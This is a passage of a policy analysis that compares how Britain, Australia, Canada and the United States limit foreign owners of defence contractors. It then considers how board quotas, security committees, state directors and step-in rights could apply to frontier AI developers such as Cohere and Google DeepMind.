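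Canada would check that the buyer's country is eligible and screen the people who control the sonar maker. Because the company stores SECRET drawings, the parent would need an equivalent clearance or would have to agree not to see them. The economic test for takeovers almost certainly wouldn't apply to a company this small. Dickinson Wright's *Defence Innovation Meets Global Capital* puts the 2026 threshold at C$1.452 billion for most private buyers from World Trade Organization members, with a higher one for buyers from countries with a trade agreement. The national security test has no threshold, so the industry minister could still ask for undertakings.

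In the United States, the buyer would probably have to accept either a special security agreement, which lets it have some directors on the board, or a proxy agreement, which lets it have none. Under a special security agreement, outside directors must outnumber the buyer's. Department of Defense officials also decide whether outside directors should be a majority of the whole board, which is a stricter requirement if company executives also sit on it.

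In the table, "unknown" means that a government may have terms it doesn't publish.

| Arrangement | Who sits on the board | What the parent may see | What the state may veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, published rules | At least half British and living in the UK; British chair if evenly split | Classified material only with clearance, need to know and approval | No business decisions listed; other terms unknown |
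| UK, possible conditions | Government director or observer; vetted or independent directors | Limits can extend to unclassified information; details of most orders unknown | Moving work or transferring assets; full list in most orders unknown |
| Australia, published rules | No quota listed; cleared chief security officer on the board or in senior management; classified rules unknown | Classified material only with clearance and need to know; classified rules unknown | No business decisions listed; classified rules unknown |
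| Australia, possible conditions | Criteria for the owner's nominees; details unknown | Limits on access and storage; details unknown | Vetoes through a state-held share, if the company agrees to one; list unknown |
| Canada, published rules | No quota listed; people in control must pass screening | No classified material unless the parent has its own clearance | No business decisions listed; measures against foreign control unknown |
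| Canada, possible conditions | Canadians on the board; limits on the owner's appointments | Limits on access to data and buildings | Duty to keep supplying the government; vetoes in actual cases unknown |
| US special security agreement | Outside directors outnumber the owner's | No unauthorised access to classified or export-controlled information | No business decisions listed; tailored terms unknown |
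| US proxy agreement | Three cleared US citizens, none from the owner | No unauthorised access to classified or export-controlled information | No business decisions listed; tailored terms unknown |

The rows on possible conditions combine terms from different deals, so no single company may have had to accept every condition listed in a row. To see how the terms would work in practice, suppose the parent gives the sonar maker four orders.

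### "Send us the design files"

Every arrangement in the table stops the company from sending SECRET drawings to an uncleared engineer at head office. Canada's parent exclusion is the simplest because it treats the whole parent company as an outsider. If the parent has its own clearance instead, an engineer there still has to show a need to know.

The arrangements differ more over unclassified files, such as the design of a watertight housing. The American agreements also cover unclassified information that is under export control. A committee of the company's directors must appoint a technology control officer and adopt a technology control plan, and officials have a standard template for an electronic communications plan. These plans cover the ordinary ways a file reaches a parent company, such as a shared server or a routine email between engineers.

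The published British, Australian and Canadian clearance rules mostly leave unclassified designs to other laws, such as export controls and Canada's Controlled Goods Program. Those laws may well stop a firm from sending the designs to its foreign parent, but an owner from a close ally has a fair chance of getting permission. If a minister doesn't want the parent to have the designs at all, a takeover condition is the better tool. The published order on Gardner, for example, restricts what the company may share with its owners, whether or not the material is classified.

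### "Replace the chief executive"

The parent could carry out this order under the published rules of all three allies. In Britain, the company would have to report the change in its board immediately, and officials would repeat their checks. If the new chief executive were foreign, the parent might have to add a British director to keep the board half British. In Australia, the company would report the change in its board, and would have 14 business days to do so if the chief executive was also the chief security officer.

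Canada has slightly more power over the choice of successor. A new chief executive would probably count as a key senior official and need screening. Under Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Contract Security Manual* (2020), the company's clearance can be suspended if it fails to obtain clearance for that person. The company then has 30 days to explain how it will fix the problem. This gives the parent a good reason to choose someone acceptable, but doesn't protect the person it dismissed.

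A US proxy agreement stops the order, because the owner has no say in the business and the proxy holders choose who runs it. A special security agreement is less certain to stop it. Suppose the board has two directors from the owner, three outside directors and two company executives. The outside directors outnumber the owner's, but if both executives side with the owner, the owner wins by four votes to three. If outside directors made up a majority of the whole board, the owner would have to persuade at least one of them.

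A British minister could get a similar result by requiring an independent majority, as the Ultra undertakings did for the companies that held the sensitive work. An observer like Gardner's couldn't prevent the dismissal, though the government would at least hear the board discuss it.

### "Move production abroad"

The British clearance rules require notice before the company closes its site, and the customer controls where the classified drawings may go. But the parent can give up the contracts, return the drawings and close the factory.

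In Australia, a member of the security program must be located in the country and needs an accredited site there to hold SECRET material. A company that moves its factory abroad could therefore lose its defence work, though that won't deter a parent company that no longer wants the work. The treasurer's last-resort power might help, but Conventus Law says it is for exceptional circumstances, and moving one factory may not qualify.

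Canada's published rules create more obstacles than the table suggests. The sonar maker needs written approval before it subcontracts classified work to a company abroad, and officials must authorise the transfer of the information. It can also lose its clearance if it can't prove that it has a permanent place of business in Canada where it does the work. These rules make it hard for the parent to move production abroad and keep the contract, but they don't stop it from abandoning both the production and the contract.

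Under either American agreement, the directors' security committee must ensure that the company takes no action "deemed adverse to performance on classified contracts". The outside directors or proxy holders can therefore cite this duty when they refuse to move. But they make the decision, and the standard terms give the government no veto if they misjudge the navy's needs.

The most reliable protection against this order is a takeover condition that requires the owner to keep a named factory. Ultra Nuclear's owner, for example, must keep a UK facility that can supply British defence programmes, whoever sits on the board. For a government that cares mainly about keeping the capability, this condition may be more useful than a special security agreement, and it burdens the owner much less.

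### "Sell the firm to a buyer in a third country"

The American agreements are weakest on changes of ownership. Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner keeps its shares, and the standard terms don't require government consent to sell them. Instead, the screening committee can review the new purchase, and officials invalidate the company's clearance if the buyer completes the deal without acceptable protections. They can also find the company ineligible for clearance if they can't identify a foreign holder of 5% or more, for instance because it invests through a hedge fund.

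Britain and Australia would make the new foreign buyer notify the government before it took over, and a minister could then block the sale. Canada would refuse the company a clearance if the new owner came from an ineligible country. But the buyer can complete a purchase this small before notifying anyone, at least until the new rule on advance notice takes effect. Losing the clearance would punish the new owner but would not recover any unclassified designs it had copied.

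A government can also prepare for this order. The Australian government holds an option to buy Austal's defence subsidiary in certain circumstances, including a change of control at the parent. A special share could require government consent for the sale, as the one in Rolls-Royce does for selling a material part of its nuclear business.

### Why the order of strength changes

A proxy agreement is the strongest arrangement against the order to replace the chief executive, but does little to stop the owner from selling. The condition at Ultra Nuclear leaves the owner free to choose a new chief executive but stops it from closing the last British facility. Parent exclusion protects the classified design files but has almost no effect on the other orders. A single ranking from light to strong would have to assume that one of these dangers matters most, and governments differ on which one does.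 A navy with only one sonar supplier may worry more about the parent closing the factory than about its choice of managers.

Leaving takeover conditions aside, the allies' published rules restrict the parent's power over the board less than even a special security agreement does. In all three countries, a foreign parent could fill every seat with its own employees if they met the rules on nationality, residence and screening.

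### Trust in allies

One explanation is that the three governments expect most owners to come from friendly countries and rely on those countries' governments to protect secrets. Canada's rules are the clearest official evidence for this. They exclude owners from countries outside its network of alliances and security agreements, and let officials ask a foreign government to clear a company on its own territory. In an article republished on Mondaq, the law firm Dickinson Wright similarly advises Canadian defence start-ups to prefer Canadian capital and investors from allied countries.

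The explanation fits Britain less well, because ministers declined to sort countries into friendly and unfriendly, and the requirement for a half-British board applies to owners from any country. British officials consider obligations under international security agreements, but the published policy does not offer lighter terms to owners from allied countries.

Trust also doesn't explain why the United States is stricter. Its officials consider security agreements with the owner's government too, yet they keep BAE Systems' American business under a special security agreement even though Britain is one of their country's closest allies. They may have more secrets to protect, or may think that a friendly government can't guarantee a private company's conduct.

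### Smaller home industries

A country with few defence manufacturers may also be reluctant to demand terms that drive foreign owners away. The Pentagon can offer contracts large enough to make a proxy board worth accepting. An owner might decide that an Australian or Canadian contract isn't worth the loss of control, which could leave that country's navy without a local supplier.

This is plausible, but it remains an inference, because none of the three governments gives it as a reason in its published clearance rules. The nearest official statements concern fair competition. The Ministry of Defence states that its clearances operate "in accordance with the principles of free trade", and the UK government's *Industrial Security departmental responsibilities*, an older guide, warned that unfairly excluding companies from bidding could lead to legal challenges. Both mainly concerned companies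 that had no clearance yet, whether or not they were foreign-owned.

A small industry can also lead a government to impose stricter terms. Dependence on one factory gives its owner more bargaining power, but it also gives the government a better reason to insist on control. The UK government imposed much stricter terms on Ultra PMES, a sole-source supplier, than on Ultra Nuclear. Bennett Jones expects, in *Impacts of the Federal Defence Industrial Strategy on the Canadian M&A Landscape*, that the strategy's emphasis on sovereignty and Canadian suppliers will influence how Canadian officials assess foreign takeovers. Industry size alone therefore doesn't predict how strict the terms will be.

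### Discretion in place of standard forms

The best-supported explanation is that the allies prefer to decide case by case. The Australian Department of Defence built its security framework on "managed flexibility". In its guidance, the department warns against controls so prescriptive that people merely comply with them, and tells staff to treat most provisions as guidance unless they are marked mandatory. Canada's program also keeps the final decision on foreign owners to itself.

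American officials also have plenty of discretion, and can add any safeguard they think necessary. But they start from templates that a senior Pentagon official has approved, and the agency that clears contractors can change only minor terms without further approval. A company that disputes the terms can appeal within 30 days, and the agency then has 30 days to decide or estimate when it will. An owner therefore knows roughly what it will have to accept, and even a busy or inexperienced official has a reasonable agreement to offer.

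Standard forms also make it easier to supervise many companies. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense Contractors Must Disclose Thy Owner*, the rule the Pentagon proposed in May 2026 would extend ownership reviews to contractors and lower-tier suppliers that hold nothing classified. Officials could hardly negotiate a separate arrangement with each of them.

Some of Canada's flexibility may have come from the lack of a method rather than a deliberate choice. Canada used standard forms for parent exclusion, so it did not object to them in principle. But Public Services and Procurement Canada found that its Controlled Goods Program had no formal risk-based approach to foreign ownership, and another departmental evaluation recommended that the Contract Security Program include one in a new risk framework.

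### Whether secret terms are just as strict

Defenders of the allied approach can reply that the published rules are only the minimum, and that officials demand much more in private when they distrust an owner. The Ultra undertakings show that this can happen. They gave the boards of the sensitive companies an independent majority, as a special security agreement might. They also added two things that the standard American terms lack: a government director with a veto, and a power to force a sale. Anyone who had read only the British clearance policy would have greatly underestimated what ministers could obtain.

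But Ultra was a prominent takeover of a company that worked on Trident submarines, so it is weak evidence of how officials treat a sonar maker that has belonged to the same foreign group for 20 years and renews its clearance without publicity. Strict private terms also depend on an official noticing the problem, asking for the terms and later checking that the company is following them. Australian auditors found in 2021 that the department didn't know which of its contracts should have required membership of the security program, so officials can't have tailored terms for suppliers they hadn't identified.

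The reply is convincing for important takeovers, where a minister must decide and specialists examine the deal, but it remains unproven for routine clearances. The governments could settle much of the question by publishing how many foreign-owned suppliers have independent directors, a security committee or a parent under exclusion, without naming the companies.

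## Applying these tools to frontier AI developers in several countries

Like a sonar maker, a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) can have a foreign parent or foreign shareholders. A government may want to limit what those owners learn and decide for much the same reasons. But the developer's most sensitive asset is usually commercial property rather than a classified document, and it may be stored on computers in another country.

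That asset is the model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't reliably get the copy back. Governments may also care about security decisions, such as how many employees can access the weights, and about release decisions, such as when customers get a new model and with what restrictions.

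### How screening law treats AI companies

AI is one of the sectors in which Britain requires buyers to notify the government. In March 2026 ministers announced changes that will raise the number of sectors from 17 to 19, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK government confirms changes to NSIA mandatory notification sectors* (2026). Dechert reports that the changes will also narrow the AI sector to exclude "off-the-shelf" systems used for standard business tasks. Ministers want fewer notifications of low-risk deals, according to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act notifiable acquisition specification of qualifying entities regulations*. Bristows' *Changes announced to the UK FDI mandatory notification regime* expected the new definition to take effect later in 2026. The narrower definition should make no difference to a company that trains its own models, because developing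 AI is its main business.

Australia's definition of a national security business has no AI category. An AI developer meets the definition if, for example, it supplies critical technology for military use or has access to classified information. A company that sells a chatbot to the public might therefore fall outside the definition until it wins a defence contract, although the treasurer also reviews large purchases of any kind.

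Canada has regularly subjected AI companies to national security reviews since 2020. Blakes expects the coming rule on advance notice, which will probably cover AI, to take effect in 2026 or early 2027. It will apply to investors from every country, with no faster route for those from close allies.

None of the three governments appears to have published a screening decision that puts conditions on the board of a company developing advanced models. The obvious British candidate for such conditions is Google DeepMind, which is based in London and develops Google's main AI models. But Google bought DeepMind in 2014, too long ago for ministers to call in the deal, so they would need a new transaction to review. They may also learn of fewer transactions, since Dechert reports that the government intends to stop requiring notification of certain reorganisations within a corporate group.

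### Two governments buy into Cohere

The closest example of state board rights at an AI developer involves Cohere, a Toronto company. It is an imperfect example because Cohere has focused on smaller models for businesses, though its chief executive calls it one of the few companies building frontier AI. On 16 September 2026, Cohere signed an agreement to combine with Germany's Aleph Alpha. The merged company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and Cohere (2026) promised "safeguards and oversight mechanisms" in both countries without describing them.

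There is no public record of a Canadian national security review. When the companies first announced the deal in April, BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany's Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* mentioned approval by the German government and possibly the European Union, but not by Canada. This is unsurprising because Canada's law covers foreign investment in Canadian businesses, and here the Canadian company was the buyer. However, the German retail group Schwarz is also investing in Cohere. Canadian ministers could review that investment, and may already have done so without announcing it.

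Canada has instead become a shareholder in Cohere. Later that autumn Prime Minister Mark Carney announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion, to be paid in stages. According to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*, the company agreed to keep its headquarters and incorporation in Canada, report regularly on its commitments, and continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government has not disclosed the size of its stake. If it paid the full amount at the valuation of nearly C$36 billion reported in BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*, it would own a little over 4%. A stake that small would carry little voting power, so the government's influence depends on terms it hasn't published.

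Germany plans to pay €1 for its stake in Cohere. The purchase resembles Britain's special shares in BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, because a tiny holding brings what NewsBreak's *Germany investing symbolic €1 stake in Canadian AI firm Cohere* called "extensive special rights". dpa-AFX's *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere* (2026) reported that the digital ministry confirmed the plan on 26 November. A spokesman described the rights as governance guarantees that protect digital sovereignty, but the commitments he named concerned competitiveness, jobs, research and investment in Germany. These would not keep a shareholder away from the model weights or delay an unsafe release, though the ministry may have obtained other rights that would.

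### What each tool would protect

No government appears to have published a plan for applying these defence tools to a frontier AI developer, so the assessments below are inferences from how the tools work at defence companies.

A nationality quota for directors would protect very little, because it does not make them independent of the owner or good at judging whether a model is safe. It could have an effect only if it applied to the board that decides on security and releases, which may not be the local company's board.

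Vetting directors would help protect sensitive discussions, such as those about how an intruder might steal a model's weights. But a vetted director may still vote for a reckless release. AI companies also recruit from many countries, so a developer would need governments to recognise one another's clearances. Otherwise it might have to choose its directors from a small group of people with the right nationality but little technical knowledge.

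A government observer, like the one at Gardner Aerospace, could warn officials about a planned release or a cut in the security budget. But executives may make such decisions within a week, between board meetings, so the observer would need the right to attend whichever committee approves releases, and advance notice of its decisions. Officials would also need the power to delay a release, since an observer can't vote. Canada could also use a government-approved monitor whom the investor pays for, an option Blakes describes. A monitor who worked at the company every day would probably learn more than an observer who came to board meetings.

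A security committee seems the most useful of these tools for protecting weights. It could decide which employees may copy them, approve the security budget and order tests of the company's defences. To do this well, it would need members independent of the owner, authority to overrule managers, and technical staff like the group that monitors security at the merged Vodafone and Three. Its written remit would also have to name the weights, because a committee responsible only for classified contracts might have no authority over them.

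Giving the same committee control over model releases would be harder. Its security work would mostly involve keeping secrets, but a release has benefits as well as dangers, and reasonable people disagree about how to weigh them. The committee would need a standard for refusing a release, such as tests showing that the model helps people carry out cyberattacks. Without one, members could delay a model because it competes with a product they favour, or they could approve every release.

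Parent exclusion, which keeps a Canadian subsidiary's classified documents from its owner, could in principle keep model weights from an owner too. But the Canadian forms cover protected and classified information, and weights are usually neither. A government would have to classify the weights or write a new promise that explicitly covers them. The promise would also have to cover more than the weights file. A parent that can't download a model may still be able to ask it millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. And if the parent runs the computers the subsidiary uses for training, it may be able to reach the weights regardless of its board's resolutions.

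A separate company, like the SecureCos at Ultra, would be hard to create around a general-purpose model. Ultra could move particular defence contracts and their equipment into new companies, but an AI developer typically uses the same model, researchers and computers for all its customers. It could more easily set up a separate company to run a copy of a finished model for the government, with its own servers and cleared staff. This would protect the government's data and keep the service going if the parent tried to withdraw it. But the copy would soon be out of date, so the parent would have to promise new versions. The separate company would also have no control over the copies the parent kept.

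Step-in rights would let a government take over the weights, or the company that holds them, if the owner became a danger. In theory, they could protect the weights, security and releases. In practice, the government would need the weights, enough computing power and cooperative engineers within its jurisdiction. It would also need a lot of money if it had to pay a fair price, since Cohere's recent valuation is several times what Cobham paid for Ultra. A forced sale also couldn't guarantee that the old owner had deleted every copy of the weights. The right would have to come into force early, because taking over a company after it has published its weights achieves very little.

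### A British subsidiary with its weights in America

Suppose an American developer has a subsidiary in London with 300 researchers. The parent trains its models in Texas and keeps the weights there, and the London staff work on the models remotely. Suppose also that British ministers have secured three controls at the subsidiary: a board on which half the directors are British, a government observer and an independent security committee.

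The parent now decides to release a new model before its safety tests are finished. The release doesn't need the London board's approval, so the British directors can't block it, and the observer may first learn of it from the news. The directors can stop London staff from helping with the launch, and perhaps refuse to sell the model to British customers through the subsidiary. But the parent can use its American staff instead and sell to those customers directly.

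Security decisions are just as hard for the London committee to influence. It can control how its own researchers log in and what they may download. This is worth doing because a thief might get in through a poorly protected branch office. But the committee can't order better security in Texas or reduce the number of American employees with access. Parent exclusion would not help here either, since the parent already holds the secrets and shares them with the subsidiary.

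British step-in rights would give the government an office, some contracts and the chance to employ 300 people, if they agreed to stay. The weights would remain in Texas. An American court might enforce a promise by the parent to hand them over, but American export controls could make the transfer unlawful.

Company law creates the basic difficulty, whichever tool a government chooses. A subsidiary's directors manage the subsidiary but have no authority over its shareholder, and making them more independent doesn't give them any. Insulation works at a defence company because the secrets and the factory are inside the insulated company. It can still protect whatever is inside the London company, such as British government data or research that the staff have not yet shared with the parent.

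To bind the parent, a government has to get a promise from the parent itself. Britain did this when it had Advent sign the Ultra undertakings, and when it made ESCO's parent subject to the order on Ultra PMES. But in both cases it had a purchase to approve. Without one, it could put terms into a contract for AI services, such as a month's notice of new releases and a right to test them. An American developer might accept those terms to win a large contract, or it might decide that one customer in Britain isn't worth delaying releases everywhere else by a month.

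Britain is in a stronger position with Google DeepMind, because so much of Google's AI expertise is in London. If British law restricted the work there, Google couldn't easily replace the researchers. But such a law would be ordinary regulation of activity in Britain, and would apply whoever owned the company. Requiring DeepMind's directors to be British would still not give Britain control over what Google does with a finished model.

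### A foreign investor with a fifth of the shares

The tools look more useful when a foreign investor wants 20% of the shares in a developer that trains its models and makes its decisions in its home country.

The countries differ on whether the investor must notify the government before buying. Australia normally requires advance notice of a stake this size in a national security business. According to Paul, Weiss, an investor in Britain must notify only if it also gains the right to pass or block a class of company resolution. Ministers could still call in the deal, as they did at Vodafone. Canada doesn't yet generally require advance notice of minority stakes, but its coming rule will cover some of them.

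The percentage an investor owns is a poor measure of how much power it will have. The law firm Davies' guide for foreign investors, *Investment Canada Act*, lists other things that Canadian officials may consider: vetoes, board seats, involvement in daily management, and commercial arrangements such as rights that arise if the company defaults on a contract. A passive investor that can't see confidential information is less worrying, even in a strategically important business.

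Schwarz Group's investment in Aleph Alpha shows how much influence an investor can gain with a stake of this size. Schwarz held around 20% of the company and was gaining say over its strategy and staff, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. In August 2025 a former head of the online business of Lidl, which Schwarz owns, became joint chief executive with the founder, Jonas Andrulis. By October Andrulis had given up the post. Aleph Alpha had already stopped competing to build large language models, so its other investors may have wanted a change too. Both companies are German, so this was not foreign control, but a foreign investor with the same stake might gain similar influence.

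Schwarz's cloud business, Stackit, will also host Cohere's AI systems. An investor that supplies the computers can have influence through both its board seat and the hosting contract, and a condition on the board seat would address only the first. To protect the weights, the government would also have to examine the hosting contract. It could, for instance, require the developer to hold the encryption keys and to keep a second supplier ready in case the investor threatened to switch off the machines.

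A minister who approved the 20% stake could combine several conditions. The minister could require the investor's nominee to leave the room when directors discuss the security of the weights, and could bar the nominee from the security committee. The minister could also require the investor to get fresh approval before buying more shares, as Hanwha would have to at Austal. Davies lists other conditions that Canada could impose, including a security-cleared compliance officer, outside audits on request, government inspections, and advance notice to the minister of new employees who would have access to sensitive technology. Giving advance notice would be slow at a company that hires researchers every week, so this condition would work best for the few jobs with access to complete weights.

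These conditions could protect quite well against the investor, but they would do much less about the people who own the other 80%. If the domestic founders want to release a dangerous model, a rule that excludes the foreign nominee from the discussion doesn't stop them, and it might remove the one director who would have objected. Screening law covers risks that arise from a deal, so a government worried about the developer's own judgement needs a law that applies to all developers.

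### When several countries want seats on one board

A developer with important operations in several countries could face a nationality rule in each. Canada has no such quota at present, but suppose it and Britain both applied Britain's clearance rule to the same eight-member board. Each would require half the seats, so four British and four Canadian directors would fill the board. Each would also require a chair of its own nationality, and a chair with both nationalities could satisfy both countries.

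If Australia then adopted the same rule, no board could satisfy all three countries. Each would require half the seats, for a total of 12 on a board of eight, and each country's half would grow with the size of the board. Appointing more dual nationals would not help, because the rule also requires the directors to live in the country.

Stricter nationality rules for boards conflict more readily. Britain required every director of Ultra's SecureCos to be British. If a second country required every director to be one of its own citizens, it could not have even one qualified director on such a board, let alone share the chair.

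Governments could avoid the arithmetic by applying their quotas to local subsidiaries rather than the parent's board. But then, as with the London laboratory, the local directors couldn't decide what the parent does. Governments could also agree to recognise one another's directors, so that an Australian with a suitable clearance counted towards a shared allied quota. This would be easier for countries that already exchange secrets, but they would still have to decide what happens when their interests differ.

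Cohere may soon test this, because Canada and Germany have each asked for jobs, research and investment within their own borders. If the company could afford only one new research centre, it might struggle to satisfy both. Neither government has announced a quota for directors or a veto over releases, so for now any conflict between the two sets of promises is mainly about money.

### The voluntary measures of September 2026

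American developers have made promises that would apply at the parent company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic had committed to this and that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would match it.

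On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

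These measures resemble some of the defence tools. An embedded evaluator is a little like the government's observer at Gardner, but works for an outside organisation. The evaluator can also examine the model itself, which may reveal dangers that never appear in a board paper. An auditor can check whether the company follows its own controls. The board committee could do the work of a security committee if its members were independent and could overrule managers. Unlike a British condition on a London subsidiary, all three would operate where the important decisions are made. Google's signature could even bring some benefit to Google DeepMind.

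These promises are weakly enforced. A developer that dismisses its evaluators or ignores its auditor when they become inconvenient risks bad publicity, whereas breaking a British final order can lead to heavy fines or prison. The value of this oversight also depends on who selects and pays the evaluators and auditors, whether they can see the most capable unreleased models, and whether they can publish their findings without the company's permission.

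It is unclear how far the companies have put either measure into practice. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). His appointment doesn't show that any company has hired its auditor or given a board committee real power.

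Allied governments could make these promises firmer without waiting for American law by refusing to buy a developer's services unless its parent agreed by contract to keep the evaluators and share the auditor's findings. These terms would be easier to negotiate than a new set of national directors, because the companies have already accepted the principle. Several countries could also get the same information without any of them having a seat on the board.

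### Whether state directors would concentrate control

The more powerful tools face a serious objection if the worry about frontier AI is that too few people control it. A state-appointed director may only add a government to those few, or put the government in charge. A ministry that can veto releases, see unpublished research and force a sale might use those powers to favour its own agencies or pressure a company that criticises it.

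Governments' stakes in Cohere make this a practical concern. In BetaKit's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake*, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment provides "a seat at the table to control and build this technology" and that jobs and revenue targets were key to the payment milestones. A minister with those targets has a reason to want a profitable product released soon, even if safety tests give reason to wait. The same government works with Cohere on AI safety and on using AI in public services.

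Germany could be in a similar position. It intends to be a major customer of the merged company and is considering a larger shareholding. *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere* relays a report by *Der Spiegel* that money could come from a secret €4 billion item in the 2027 budget. A government that owns shares in a supplier, buys from it and supervises it may judge it poorly.

The best answer is to limit the state director's powers, as at Ultra, where the veto covers only decisions that threaten the sensitive work. At an AI developer, the veto could cover the security of model weights and a short list of dangerous capabilities, but not prices, political content or the choice of customers. A veto is also safer than a power to give orders, because it lets the government block the company's decisions without making its own.

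Even a veto can concentrate power if a government blocks the public release of a powerful model and then uses the model itself. A sensible remit would therefore forbid the government to demand special access to a model it had vetoed, perhaps with a narrow exception for testing. The Ultra terms offer no precedent for such a rule, because the armed forces were meant to be the main users of the sensitive equipment.

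Publishing the terms would make abuse easier to spot, and the Ultra undertakings are a better model for this than most British final orders. The public could learn who appoints the director, which decisions need the director's consent and how often the director has refused it, without learning how the company protects its model weights.

Courts could then hold the director to the remit. They could do so more effectively if its terms were precise than if it gave a general power to protect national security, because British judges have left the assessment of security risks to ministers. A company would have a fair chance of proving that a veto over its advertising was unlawful, but little chance of proving that a minister was wrong to call a model dangerous.

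Several bodies could also share the power to appoint directors. A minister, an independent regulator and a parliamentary committee might each choose one, or allied governments might each do so. Each would have to be limited to dismissing its own appointee, or the most powerful could replace the others' appointees. The voting rule would matter even more. If every appointee had a veto, any one government could block the release of a model that all the others wanted. Under majority voting, a country could be outvoted on a release it considered a threat to its security, and it would probably then look for a way to act alone.
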